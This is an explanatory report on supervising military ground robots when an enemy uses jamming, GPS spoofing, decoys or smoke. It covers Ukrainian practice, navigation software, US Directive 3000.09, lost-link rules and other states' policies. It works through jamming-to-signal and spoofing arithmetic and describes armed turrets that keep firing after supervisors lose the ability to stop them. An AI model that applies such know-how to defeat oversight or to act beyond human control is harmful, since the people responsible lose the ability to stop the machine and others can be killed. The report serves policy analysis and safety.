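# Human supervision and certification of military ground robots under jamming, deception and degraded sensing

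## What does it mean to supervise a military ground robot in a contested environment?

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), or ground robot, is a land vehicle with no one aboard. Armies use ground robots to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, clear mines, scout and, less often, shoot. A person at a distance remains in charge of the robot through a screen, a controller and a communications link. Supervising the robot means following what it does and being able to redirect or stop it. In a contested environment, an enemy tries to block or falsify the communications, navigation or sensing that the robot and its supervisor depend on.

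Supervising a military ground robot currently mostly means driving it remotely. *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations* (Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček, 2026) compared experience from Syria, Gaza and Ukraine and concluded that many of the vehicles in use are "predominantly remotely operated". *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, describes the same pattern in Ukraine. Onboard autonomy tends to cover narrow tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator.

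Military ground robots mostly do haulage. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, a report by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, logistics and evacuation make up roughly 95 percent of robot tasks and combat 2 percent, according to Bidochko (2026) in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. When Böhm and colleagues asked ten military practitioners to pick up to three roles with the best short-term prospects, nine chose resupply, two chose direct fire support and nobody chose autonomous attack. The panel was tiny, but its answers match what Ukrainian units do.

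*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack near Dobropillya in which operators used two ground robots with heavy machine guns and three aerial drones to kill a five-man Russian squad. *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink* (Amir, 2026) reports that the army is also converting these older US-made military trucks to remote control over a commercial satellite network.

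### One supply run

Trucks bring ammunition, water and batteries to a distribution point in the rear. From there, according to Bidochko, the loads pass to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Each handover shrinks the load and creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can detect. The robot carries the load from the last place a conventional vehicle can reach at tolerable risk to the position.

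Suppose a tracked robot sets off on that last stretch with both a link to a remote driver and the equipment to drive itself. Most robots at the front have much less self-driving equipment. *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (Marsal, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete set of self-driving software built at a joint laboratory of the French defence AI agency and the engineering school ENSTA. The design shows the steps between sensor readings and the movement of the tracks.

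The robot first needs to know how far away the things around it are. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. It is accurate, but it draws about 20 watts, compared with 2 for a camera, and an enemy can detect it more easily. The alternative is a single camera. A neural network estimates which parts of the image are nearer or farther, and the software converts those estimates into metres using points it has tracked from frame to frame.

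The software then builds a map by turning the cloud of points upside down and simulating a stiff cloth falling onto it. The cloth settles along the inverted ground, and the distance from the cloth to any remaining point gives the height of an obstacle. In the French trials, anything over 30 centimetres counted as impassable. One planning program searches the map for the best route to the goal, and another adjusts that route as the robot moves and issues the speed and steering commands.

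All of this requires an estimate of where the robot is. Marsal and colleagues combine three inputs: satellite positioning, an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation, and the apparent motion of the scene in the camera. The method is an extended Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the robot's position from its motion and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In one dimension the correction is:

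new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

Here P is the variance (the expected squared error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. If P is 9 square metres and R is 1, then K is 0.9, and the filter moves its estimate nine-tenths of the way to the position the satellite receiver gives. This is correct when the signal is genuine. If a false signal gives a position 20 metres from the predicted one, the estimate moves 18 metres towards the false position, unless the software rejects so large a jump.

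The link carries video and status reports to the operator and commands back to the robot. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb-disposal technician, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that Ukrainian units use satellite terminals, line-of-sight radio, fibre-optic cable and airborne relays, depending on range, terrain and jamming. Each option has drawbacks. An enemy cannot jam a cable, but the cable limits how far the robot can go, and a blast or rough ground can cut it. The satellite terminals often deliver as little as 10 megabits per second, so the video is poor.

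According to Böhm and colleagues, a good control station shows the robot's position, condition, communications status, sensor picture and relation to other units. Operators can have much poorer information. In Afghanistan in 2013, Rivero spent nearly forty minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. None of the robot's four cameras showed clearly what the tracks were about to hit, so every few metres Rivero stopped, switched between feeds and tried to piece together a three-dimensional picture from four grainy images.

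Better cameras would only partly close this gap. In *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of research on remote driving over rough terrain, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the operator judges the ground from incomplete and delayed feedback, while the software uses local sensors. Their assessments of the same slope can differ. An operator may refuse ground that the robot could cross, or override a warning because of past experience.

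Links also drop out mid-journey. Bidochko recounts an evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026 in which a robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way, over 12 hours, to fetch a casualty. An attack drone struck it and it briefly lost communications, yet the wounded soldier survived. Before a trip, someone has to program the robot's lost-link behaviour, which determines whether it stops, waits, turns back or carries on when it loses communications.

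### Who drives and who aims

In teleoperation, a person continuously drives the robot or aims its weapon over the link. In supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Feng and colleagues place two modes between these. In safeguarded teleoperation, the person drives, but the software can block a dangerous command. In shared control, both contribute to the steering. Real systems blend these modes and shift between them during a single trip as terrain and workload change.

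Weapons need a separate vocabulary. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the governing US Department of Defense directive, classifies them by who selects the target, regardless of how the vehicle drives. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though its software may still find candidates, track them, time the shot or guide the round. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is still autonomous if a person is watching and can stop it; the directive calls this type "operator-supervised".

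So a single vehicle can be at two levels at once. Software may steer it along a track while a soldier kilometres away aims and fires its machine gun by remote control. Conversely, a person could drive a vehicle by joystick while its turret picked its own targets, which would make the turret an autonomous weapon. Bidochko reports that in July 2026 a Ukrainian sea drone landed a ground robot on the Kinburn Spit, where the robot engaged targets with a remotely operated gun that had AI-assisted targeting. If a person chose each target, the gun was semi-autonomous in the US sense, however much the software helped with aiming. Calling the whole machine "autonomous" or "remote-controlled" hides the most important distinction, which is between how the vehicle is driven and how its weapon is controlled.

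### Why the ground is harder than the air or the open sea

A ground robot has to judge every metre of terrain, whereas an aircraft at altitude has mostly empty space around it and a vessel on the open sea has a broadly level surface. Whether the robot can cross depends on the combination of the slope, the surface and its own weight, grip and clearance, and a camera image is poor evidence of how deep mud is. Wheels and tracks are cheap and easy to repair, but RAND notes that infantry can climb, jump and wade through places that wheels and tracks cannot cross.

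A map built from heights can represent tall grass as a wall, although a robot could drive straight through it. Ditches pose the opposite problem because the ground is missing, and Marsal and colleagues leave this unsolved. In their simulations with trees and rocks as obstacles and goals no more than 30 metres away, the lidar version, using the real robot's settings, reached its goal in 22 of 30 runs. With slopes and high grass added, it reached its goal in 12. The camera version fell from 25 to 15. These are small samples from one piece of software, but the drop is large, and the simulations included no adversary trying to stop the robot.

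Trees also interfere with positioning. Böhm and colleagues cite studies in which the accuracy of satellite navigation fell markedly in forest and complex terrain.

Then there is the antenna. A robot that keeps low to avoid being seen carries its antenna close to the earth, where banks, walls and vegetation block the path to the operator. Even flat, open ground does damage, because the wave reflected off the earth partly cancels the direct one. In the standard textbook approximation for long distances over flat ground, received power is proportional to

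(h₁² × h₂²) / d⁴

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas and d is the distance between them. Doubling the distance cuts the power to a sixteenth. Raising the robot's antenna from half a metre to two metres multiplies it by sixteen, and this is much of the reason why units put relays on aerial drones. Rivero's team in Afghanistan ran into the practical version of the problem. Loss of line of sight around buildings and ditches was its most common cause of mission failure, and a technician then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand.

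Unlike aircraft, ground robots can stop without crashing, but this advantage is smaller under constant drone surveillance.

### Four kinds of interference

Methods of disrupting a robot differ in which part they attack and in how much warning the operator gets.

| Interference | Part attacked | How it works | What the operator may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Radio receivers, for the control link or for satellite navigation | Noise prevents the receiver from recovering the wanted signal | Frozen video, unanswered commands, no satellite position |
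| Spoofing | Usually the satellite-navigation receiver, and through it the position estimate | The receiver accepts a false signal as real | Perhaps nothing: the map shows a plausible but wrong position |
| Deception | The software that interprets sensor data, or the person looking at the image | A decoy, disguise or misleading pattern presents a false scene to a working sensor | A clear picture of the wrong thing |
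| Degraded sensing | Cameras and lidar | Smoke, dust, mud, darkness, weather or vegetation reduces the quality of the data | A murky image, missing obstacles or obstacles that do not exist |

Böhm and colleagues cite field experiments in which jamming could completely block the connection between a ground robot called VIGILANT and its control station. Partial loss of the connection creates a different problem, because video and commands travel in opposite directions to different receivers. An operator may still receive video but be unable to steer, or may be able to steer without receiving video.

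Crews improvise when the robot's own camera picture fails. In *Операторов наземных роботов под Владимиром научили работать в условиях РЭБ* (2026), a report by Zvezda, the Russian defence ministry's television channel, on training under jamming, an operator explains that the crew can then follow the robot from a small aerial drone. This restores a view of the robot but adds a second machine, which may have a vulnerable link of its own.

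Spoofing and deception are harder to handle than a lost video feed because the equipment appears to be working, so the operator may not know that anything is wrong. Degraded sensing can occur without an enemy, but an enemy can also cause it at a chosen moment with smoke grenades.

### Three assumptions

The case for fielding these machines under human supervision rests on three assumptions. Each is plausible on a training ground.

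1. **A person can intervene in time.** The US Department of Defense builds this into its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, whose operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". For that to happen, evidence of trouble has to reach the screen, the operator has to notice and understand it, a command has to travel back, and the machine has to respond. The sum of those delays must be shorter than the time until harm is done. A supply robot moving at 4 kilometres per hour covers about a metre each second, so a delay of two or three seconds may cost it a track in a ditch. A machine gun can do irreversible harm in the same interval. And if jamming blocks the link, the command does not arrive at all.

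2. **Operators' trust tracks reliability.** Calibrated trust means relying on a machine to the degree that it deserves in the situation at hand. Too much trust, and the operator looks away when the robot needs help. With too little, the operator drives every metre by hand and the autonomy is wasted. The trouble is that a robot has no single level of reliability to learn. A soldier who watched the French software among trees and rocks would have formed a reasonable opinion of it, and that opinion would have been badly wrong once the grass grew.

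3. **Test results predict behaviour in war.** Before a robot enters service, a responsible authority certifies it, which means deciding formally, on stated evidence, that units may use it for stated purposes under stated conditions. Those conditions of terrain, weather, task and threat form its operating conditions envelope. An enemy has every reason to push the robot outside that envelope, and can change methods after the tests are over. Even without an enemy, the choice of test matters a great deal. On a real robot over a real outdoor course, the software that Marsal and colleagues built reached its goal in all 18 runs, nine with lidar and nine with the camera. In the hardest simulated terrain, with the same settings, it failed more often than not with lidar and half the time with the camera.

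## What do military rules and doctrine require of the human?

No US rule requires a person to control an armed robot from moment to moment or approve each shot. The governing text is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or how long before the shot a person has to exercise it.

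### Most ground robots fall outside the US directive

The 2012 version of the directive excluded "unarmed, unmanned platforms". The 2023 version excludes all unarmed platforms, whether crewed or remotely operated, regardless of their autonomy. The directive therefore does not apply to a supply robot that drives itself past friendly infantry, although ordinary safety and procurement rules still do. If the Ukrainian brigade that Bidochko described were American, the directive would cover only a very small part of its robots' work.

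Both versions of the directive also exclude mines and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance over a wire. A tracked robot packed with explosives and steered into a bunker over a fibre-optic cable is arguably a hand-guided munition. The directive does apply to the same chassis fitted with a machine gun, because its opening paragraph expressly includes remotely operated armed platforms.

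Whether an armed robot counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends partly on how the military intends to use it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from the online law and security forum Just Security, gives the example of the Altius drone. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. That practice makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. The same would hold for a ground robot whose turret can pick targets in one software setting and only track them in another. Under the 2023 text, a weapon with an intended autonomous mode needs the approvals for an autonomous weapon, even if soldiers usually run it in the other mode.

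### What counts as human judgment

The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon, type of warfare or function. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which quotes that paper, adds that the standard requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require manual control.

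On that reading, an officer can satisfy the standard before the robot moves. Suppose the officer picks a stretch of road, a two-hour window and a kind of target, knowing what else is likely to be on the road. That may be enough, even if nobody is watching the screen when the gun fires.

The directive spells out conditions that make judgment possible. The control interface must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, give clear feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have trained with the weapon, and commanders may use it only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. The weapon must also work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", a requirement that relies largely on testing.

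Since 2023, the US Department of Defense has required testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons meet these demands, whereas the 2012 text required them to "ensure" it. The new wording is more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will perform in war, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The glossary defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

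Under the directive, a failure can result from jamming, spoofing or decoys as well as from software errors and human mistakes. If an enemy fools a robot into shooting at the wrong vehicle, that counts as a failure of the weapon, and its designers and testers should have planned for it.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than its text. "Human in the loop" usually means that a person selects or approves each target, while "human on the loop" means that a person watches and can stop the weapon. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the US news outlet NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Neither version of the directive contains the phrase "human in the loop". Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense at its release that the directive "does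 not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The Pentagon official may still have described practice accurately, since Just Security says it knows of no reports that the US fields offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon has not directly denied fielding them.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before units receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon's design, training and tactics allow for human judgment, and that it performs "under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions".

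Several uses are exempt. The table applies both versions to the kinds of robot an army might plausibly field.

| Robot | Senior review under the 2012 text | Senior review under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Supply robot that drives itself, unarmed | None: outside the directive | None: outside the directive |
| Gun that fires only at targets an operator has selected | Exempt, provided it cannot select new targets after losing communications | Exempt, provided it has no intended autonomous mode |
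| Turret that shoots down drones attacking the robot, with an operator able to intervene | Required | Exempt |
| Turret that selects and fires at enemy soldiers, with an operator able to intervene | Required | Required |
| Jammer that selects and disrupts enemy equipment by itself | Exempt | Exempt |

For ground robots, the important change in the directive concerns turrets that shoot down drones. In 2012 the self-defence exemption covered only installations and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 text extends it to defending remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles, provided that the targets are equipment and an operator supervises. This makes sense at a front where small drones attack robots and a person may have only seconds to react. But "operator-supervised" refers to the weapon's design, so the turret stays exempt even when jamming cuts its link in the middle of a fight. It could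 keep firing at whatever it identifies as a hostile drone while its supervisor cannot stop it. The directive's general limits on time, area and commander's intent would still apply, but only as far as engineers had built them into the turret.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior-review requirements "in cases of urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) counts among several loopholes kept from the original policy. Unlike the 2012 version, the 2023 waiver clause does not expressly preserve the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires one for every weapon the directive covers. A law Congress has since passed, reproduced in the ETO AGORA collection of AI legislation, requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons, the weapon concerned and the expected duration.

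Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the full process runs. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outside experts mostly treated the 2023 reissue of the directive as a clarification. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a working group to advise officials, but Breaking Defense (2023) found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

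### An armed robot that loses its link

The 2012 text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon did not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. A robot could keep attacking a tank that its operator had selected before the jamming began, but it could not attack one the operator had not selected.

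The 2023 version drops that sentence. The practical loss is smaller than it looks, because the old clause was a condition for skipping senior review, and officials could still approve a weapon that did not meet it. Under the 2023 definitions, a robot designed to pick new targets when its link drops has an autonomous mode, so it still needs senior review unless another exemption covers it. But the old clause was a plain engineering requirement that a tester could check by switching off the radio and watching the turret. Reaching the same conclusion now takes several steps through definitions that depend on what the department intends the weapon to do.

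A more general rule still requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must either end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. A jammed robot cannot obtain that input, so it must end the engagement, and it has to detect by itself when to do so. Compliance therefore depends on limits programmed before departure and on sensors good enough to detect when the robot has passed them. A false satellite position could cause a robot to calculate that it is still inside its permitted area after it has left.

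Neither version tells an unarmed robot, or an armed one that is merely driving, whether to stop, turn back or carry on.

### The rewrite that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set policy for AI across the US national security agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. News and web searches on 6 December 2026 found no updated directive, which leaves the January 2023 text as the latest public version. The department may have changed the policy without publishing it. By law it must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any modification, but that notice need not be public.

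The memorandum gives some idea of the direction, calling for faster adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers" but also for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, and jamming the link removes that ability. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance even outside the intended operating conditions. That is a demanding standard for a ground robot, given how badly the French navigation software performed once the terrain included grass and slopes. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment".

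Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary to question whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire and warned that foreign adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Horowitz, a former official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to put reliability first, and that Congress was the better place to secure the human role in decisions about force.

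The rewrite also followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic after the company refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many observers see the dispute as the reason for the memorandum's order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict government use.

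### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote a fuller version of the human role into its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and put the existing review process into law. As the Arms Control Association describes it, systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an engagement
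- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

The committee also wants a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In the same draft, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it is hardly trying to slow their adoption.

The bill's list of functions is easier to check than the directive's phrase about judgment, and records of target selection would let investigators reconstruct why a robot fired. The list is weakest under jamming, because a manual-control mechanism helps little if commands cannot reach the robot. NOTUS also points out that the bill still does not spell out what human judgment would look like.

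The committee's provisions will not be law until the House and Senate pass the same defence bill and the president signs it. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that each chamber released a version on 8 December, with differences still to settle.

### From the directive to the platoon

Directive 3000.09 leaves daily practice to doctrine, the published guidance on how forces fight. The services must write doctrine, tactics and training for each weapon, and review them periodically so that operators and commanders understand its limits, including those an enemy can impose. When an autonomous weapon needs senior approval, the reviewers must confirm that this material exists before units receive the weapon. A unit's manuals should therefore cover who may change a robot's lost-link setting, what the crew does when the video freezes, and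 whether the soldier watching the robot also has a sector to guard.

The US Army calls units that mix soldiers and robots human-machine integrated formations, and their organisation is still taking shape. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under an internal Pentagon memo, the command would reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, though a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo also set a deadline of 4 December for directing the services on career fields for robotics, so the US military was evidently still deciding in late 2026 what sort of job operating a robot is.

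### Other armed forces

Britain's wording is close to that of the American policy. A 2022 Ministry of Defence policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns the policy's ethical principles into duties for defence organisations and makes named senior officers responsible for them. It applies to AI throughout defence, whether or not the system is armed. It therefore covers the navigation software in a British supply robot, whereas Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software in an American one. JSP 936 does not apply to a robot that has no AI aboard and is driven by a soldier by remote control.

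The principles that NATO members adopted in 2021 are broader still, so they are unlikely to settle a dispute about a particular robot. They call for appropriate judgment and care, clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Australia gave the fullest account of advance control in a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The paper describes human control as a series of decisions, from design and legal review through testing and training to the rules for a particular operation. Control therefore does not depend on one person at a screen, which helps when an enemy jams the connection. But a flaw in an early step, such as a test course without tall grass, may go unnoticed until the robot is in use.

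China's stated position is the strictest on losing contact. In a 2022 paper for the same talks, it called autonomous weapons acceptable only if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. A robot cut off by jamming does not meet that standard. But China's description of unacceptable weapons covers only those that combine several features, such as being impossible to stop once started and being able to evolve by learning, so many autonomous weapons would fall outside it. The paper is also a diplomatic position and does not show what rules Chinese units follow.

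Russia has opposed a new treaty in those talks and holds that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Most evidence about Russian weapons concerns aerial systems. Just Security reports that Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, an attack drone Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous and able to work where jamming blocks radio control.

Ukraine's practice is better documented than any rule it has published. In Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 aerial drone raid on Russian airfields, operators picked the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security, but the aircraft could adjust their flight after losing the signal. This division of labour, in which a person chooses the target and the machine finishes the task if the link fails, also suits ground robots.

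### Is the standard too vague?

Human Rights Watch thinks so, and many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". Defenders of the directive reply that the right level of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that the directive never required a "human in the loop". The text supports them. A case makes it easier to judge whether a flexible standard gives soldiers enough guidance.

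Just Security gives a hypothetical example with aerial drones. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to look for cover. The example raises the question of whether the drones should search for them one by one.

If the order goes to an armed ground robot that can find and fire on tanks by itself, the robot is a semi-autonomous weapon under the US definition when it sets off. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group" and gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example. A general class of targets or a specific model of tank does not qualify.

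After the tanks scatter, whether the robot counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether it can still identify the tanks the operator selected. If the robot or a drone overhead has tracked each vehicle continuously since the selection, the robot is plausibly still attacking the chosen targets. If tracking has failed and the robot searches for anything that looks like the right model, it is choosing its own targets among vehicles of that type, which makes it an autonomous weapon even if it was approved as something else.

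The directive's treatment of homing missiles is a useful comparison. A missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the probability that only the selected targets are in the area its seeker searches. For scattering tanks, that probability falls very quickly with time. Suppose the tanks start from one point and drive off at speed v. After time t they could be anywhere within an area

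A = π(vt)²

If other vehicles that the software could mistake for them are spread at random, with an average of ρ per square kilometre, the probability that none of them is in that area is

P = e^(−ρA)

With an illustrative speed of 20 kilometres an hour and one lookalike for every 5 square kilometres, the search area thirty seconds after the last confirmed sighting is about 0.09 square kilometres and P is 98 percent. After five minutes the area is 8.7 square kilometres and P is 17 percent. After ten minutes P is about 0.1 percent. An argument based on a missile's short flight therefore does not apply to a robot that arrives several minutes after the last sighting.

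Under the 2023 text, a robot with a working link stops and asks its operator for input. A ground robot can do this more easily than a drone with a few minutes of battery left, though a stationary robot near enemy tanks may not last long. If the link is jammed, the robot must end the engagement when it can no longer act within the commander's intentions. Suppose the order was to attack "these tanks, in this wood, before 14:30". The robot can check the time, and it can check the location if nobody has falsified its position. It may have no way to check that the tanks are the ones the commander meant. The deleted 2012 clause would have prohibited an attack more clearly in that case, because a tank that the robot cannot match to the original formation is not one that a person has already selected.

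So the critics are right about the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Competent officers could disagree about whether the commander's judgment covered those tanks wherever they went or lapsed when the formation broke up. The phrase does not settle the question, and the definition of a target group does not specify how far apart its members may drift. Just Security notes that if the robot then hits the wrong vehicle, it is unclear whether command responsibility would extend to the officer who approved the original target.

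The defenders are right that the rules should depend on context. Searching for the scattered tanks may be quite safe in open desert with no friendly armour for 50 kilometres, but it could easily end in friendly fire in eastern Ukraine, where both armies drive Soviet-designed tanks and capture each other's. A single rule would be too strict for the desert or too loose for Ukraine. Flexibility still protects people only if someone sets limits for each mission, and the 2023 directive does not require a commander to state what the robot should do if the target group breaks up.

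Replacing "appropriate judgment" with "meaningful control" would not fix this by itself. Just Security considers the two terms equally ambiguous, as the scattered formation shows. If meaningful control includes limits set in advance, the officers can still have the same disagreement. If it requires a person to approve each tank at the moment of attack, the robot must request approval and hold its fire if no reply comes. An enemy can then protect a formation by scattering it and turning on a jammer.

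A narrower change would settle the case with fewer drawbacks. The directive could make an operator's selection expire once the weapon has lost track of the target for longer than a limit set at approval. A homing missile could have a limit of about a minute, while a slow ground robot would have to keep its targets in view or get a new decision from the operator.

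## What happens when the link is jammed or the position signal is false?

When an enemy jams a ground robot's control link, the operator can no longer steer or stop the robot, which then does whatever its crew programmed beforehand. A false position signal is harder to notice because the link can still work while the robot and its operator both rely on a map that shows the robot in the wrong place.

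### How near a robot can get to a jammer

Jamming acts on receivers, so an enemy who wants to block steering commands has to get noise into the robot's antenna. Blocking the video requires getting noise into the operator's antenna, which may be many kilometres further away. The textbook *EW 102* illustrates this with aerial drones, whose data link an enemy jams at the ground station.

Engineers measure the effect with the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S, which is the jamming power arriving at a receiver divided by the wanted power arriving there. Received power falls with distance roughly as 1/D^n, so for a robot receiving commands the ratio is:

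J/S = (Pj / Pt) × (Dt / Dj)^n

P is radiated power and D is distance to the robot. The letters j and t stand for the jammer and the operator's transmitter. The exponent n is 2 in free space and about 4 near the ground.

Suppose the operator transmits 1 watt from 4 kilometres behind the robot, and a 10-watt jammer stands 8 kilometres ahead of it. J/S is 10 × (4/8)², or 2.5, in free space and 10 × (4/8)⁴, or 0.63, near the ground. The ratio is lower near the ground because signals weaken faster with distance there, and the jammer is farther away than the operator. If the robot then drives 2 kilometres towards the jammer, both transmitters are 6 kilometres away and J/S is 10 in both cases.

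Along this line, signal and jamming are equally strong when the robot is 2.9 kilometres from its operator in free space, or 4.3 kilometres near the ground. This point only roughly marks where the link fails, because radios differ in how much jamming they tolerate. Still, an operator with a usable link at 4 kilometres could lose it within a few hundred metres.

Jamming affects the video less than the steering commands in this example. If the robot sends video from 6 kilometres away with 1 watt, J/S at the operator's receiver, 12 kilometres from the jammer, is 2.5 in free space or 0.63 near the ground. An operator can therefore still see video from a robot that no longer responds to commands. However, video needs a stronger signal because it carries far more data than the commands, which reduces this advantage.

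The formula leaves out many factors. JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022), an article in an electronic-warfare journal, adds frequency, receiver sensitivity, antenna gain and antenna height to the inputs. A model from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, also includes terrain and climate. A hill can shield the robot from the jammer, or cut it off from its operator even without jamming. A directional antenna can receive signals from behind the robot more strongly than noise from in front. Radios that spread their signal over many frequencies can keep working under jamming that would stop a simpler radio.

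Over flat ground, raising the robot's antenna strengthens the signal and the jamming equally, so it extends range but does not change the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S). Raising the operator's or the jammer's antenna does change the ratio. A jammer on a 10-metre mast gains a factor of 25 over an operator whose antenna stands at 2 metres.

The U.S. Army's 1992 jamming manual, *FM 34-40-7*, includes an example on mapped terrain in which jamming a 20-watt radio net takes 100 watts. It also warns that a jammer's signal readily exposes its position, so crews need to move it often. The robot's side can therefore respond without a better radio, by locating the jammer and shelling it.

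### RAND's wargame

An enemy who can get close to the robot needs very little power to jam it. If a 1-watt jammer is hidden 200 metres from the robot and the operator's 1-watt transmitter is 4 kilometres away, the robot receives 400 times as much power from the jammer as from the operator (a J/S of 400), even in free space.

Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of threat at RAND in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They rewrote the rules of a commercial tabletop game to pit a US company with robotic combat vehicles against a Russian one. The US side had 11 robots, four tanks and 11 infantry fighting vehicles, according to a Forbes article that Charter 97 reposted as *Russia Fails First Robotic Ground Assault*.

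In the baseline game, operators controlled the robots by radio and needed a clear line of sight to them. The Russian players placed backpack jammers before the battle, which "substantially limited" what the Americans could do with their robots. The advance slowed, and enemy fire knocked out robots that sat idle while their operators struggled to keep control.

In a second game, the Americans had more capable AI. Tarraf and colleagues concluded that remotely operated robots had distinct, easily exploited disadvantages compared with fully autonomous or crewed vehicles. That comparison is somewhat suspect because the researchers had to invent the performance of autonomous vehicles that did not exist, so the result partly reflects their assumptions. The baseline game is more convincing because ordinary radio limitations were enough to cause the problems in it.

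The game also allowed the Russian side to stay in one place, partly because reconnaissance and artillery were limited. Drones over today's front would make it harder to leave jammers and their crews in position. The players' solution was to use the robots for armed reconnaissance and often as bait, jobs in which losing one is tolerable.

### When the position is missing or false

Satellite navigation is much easier to jam than a control link. A receiver calculates its position by timing signals from several satellites. GPS signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres to reach it and arrive with a power of roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. In free space, a 1-watt jammer 10 kilometres away delivers over 10,000 times as much. Receivers can extract a signal from much stronger noise, but many fail when the interference is that strong.

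A person driving by live video can navigate without satellite positioning by following landmarks and tracks on the screen. Losing satellite positioning becomes serious when the control link fails too, because the robot then has neither a driver nor a reliable position.

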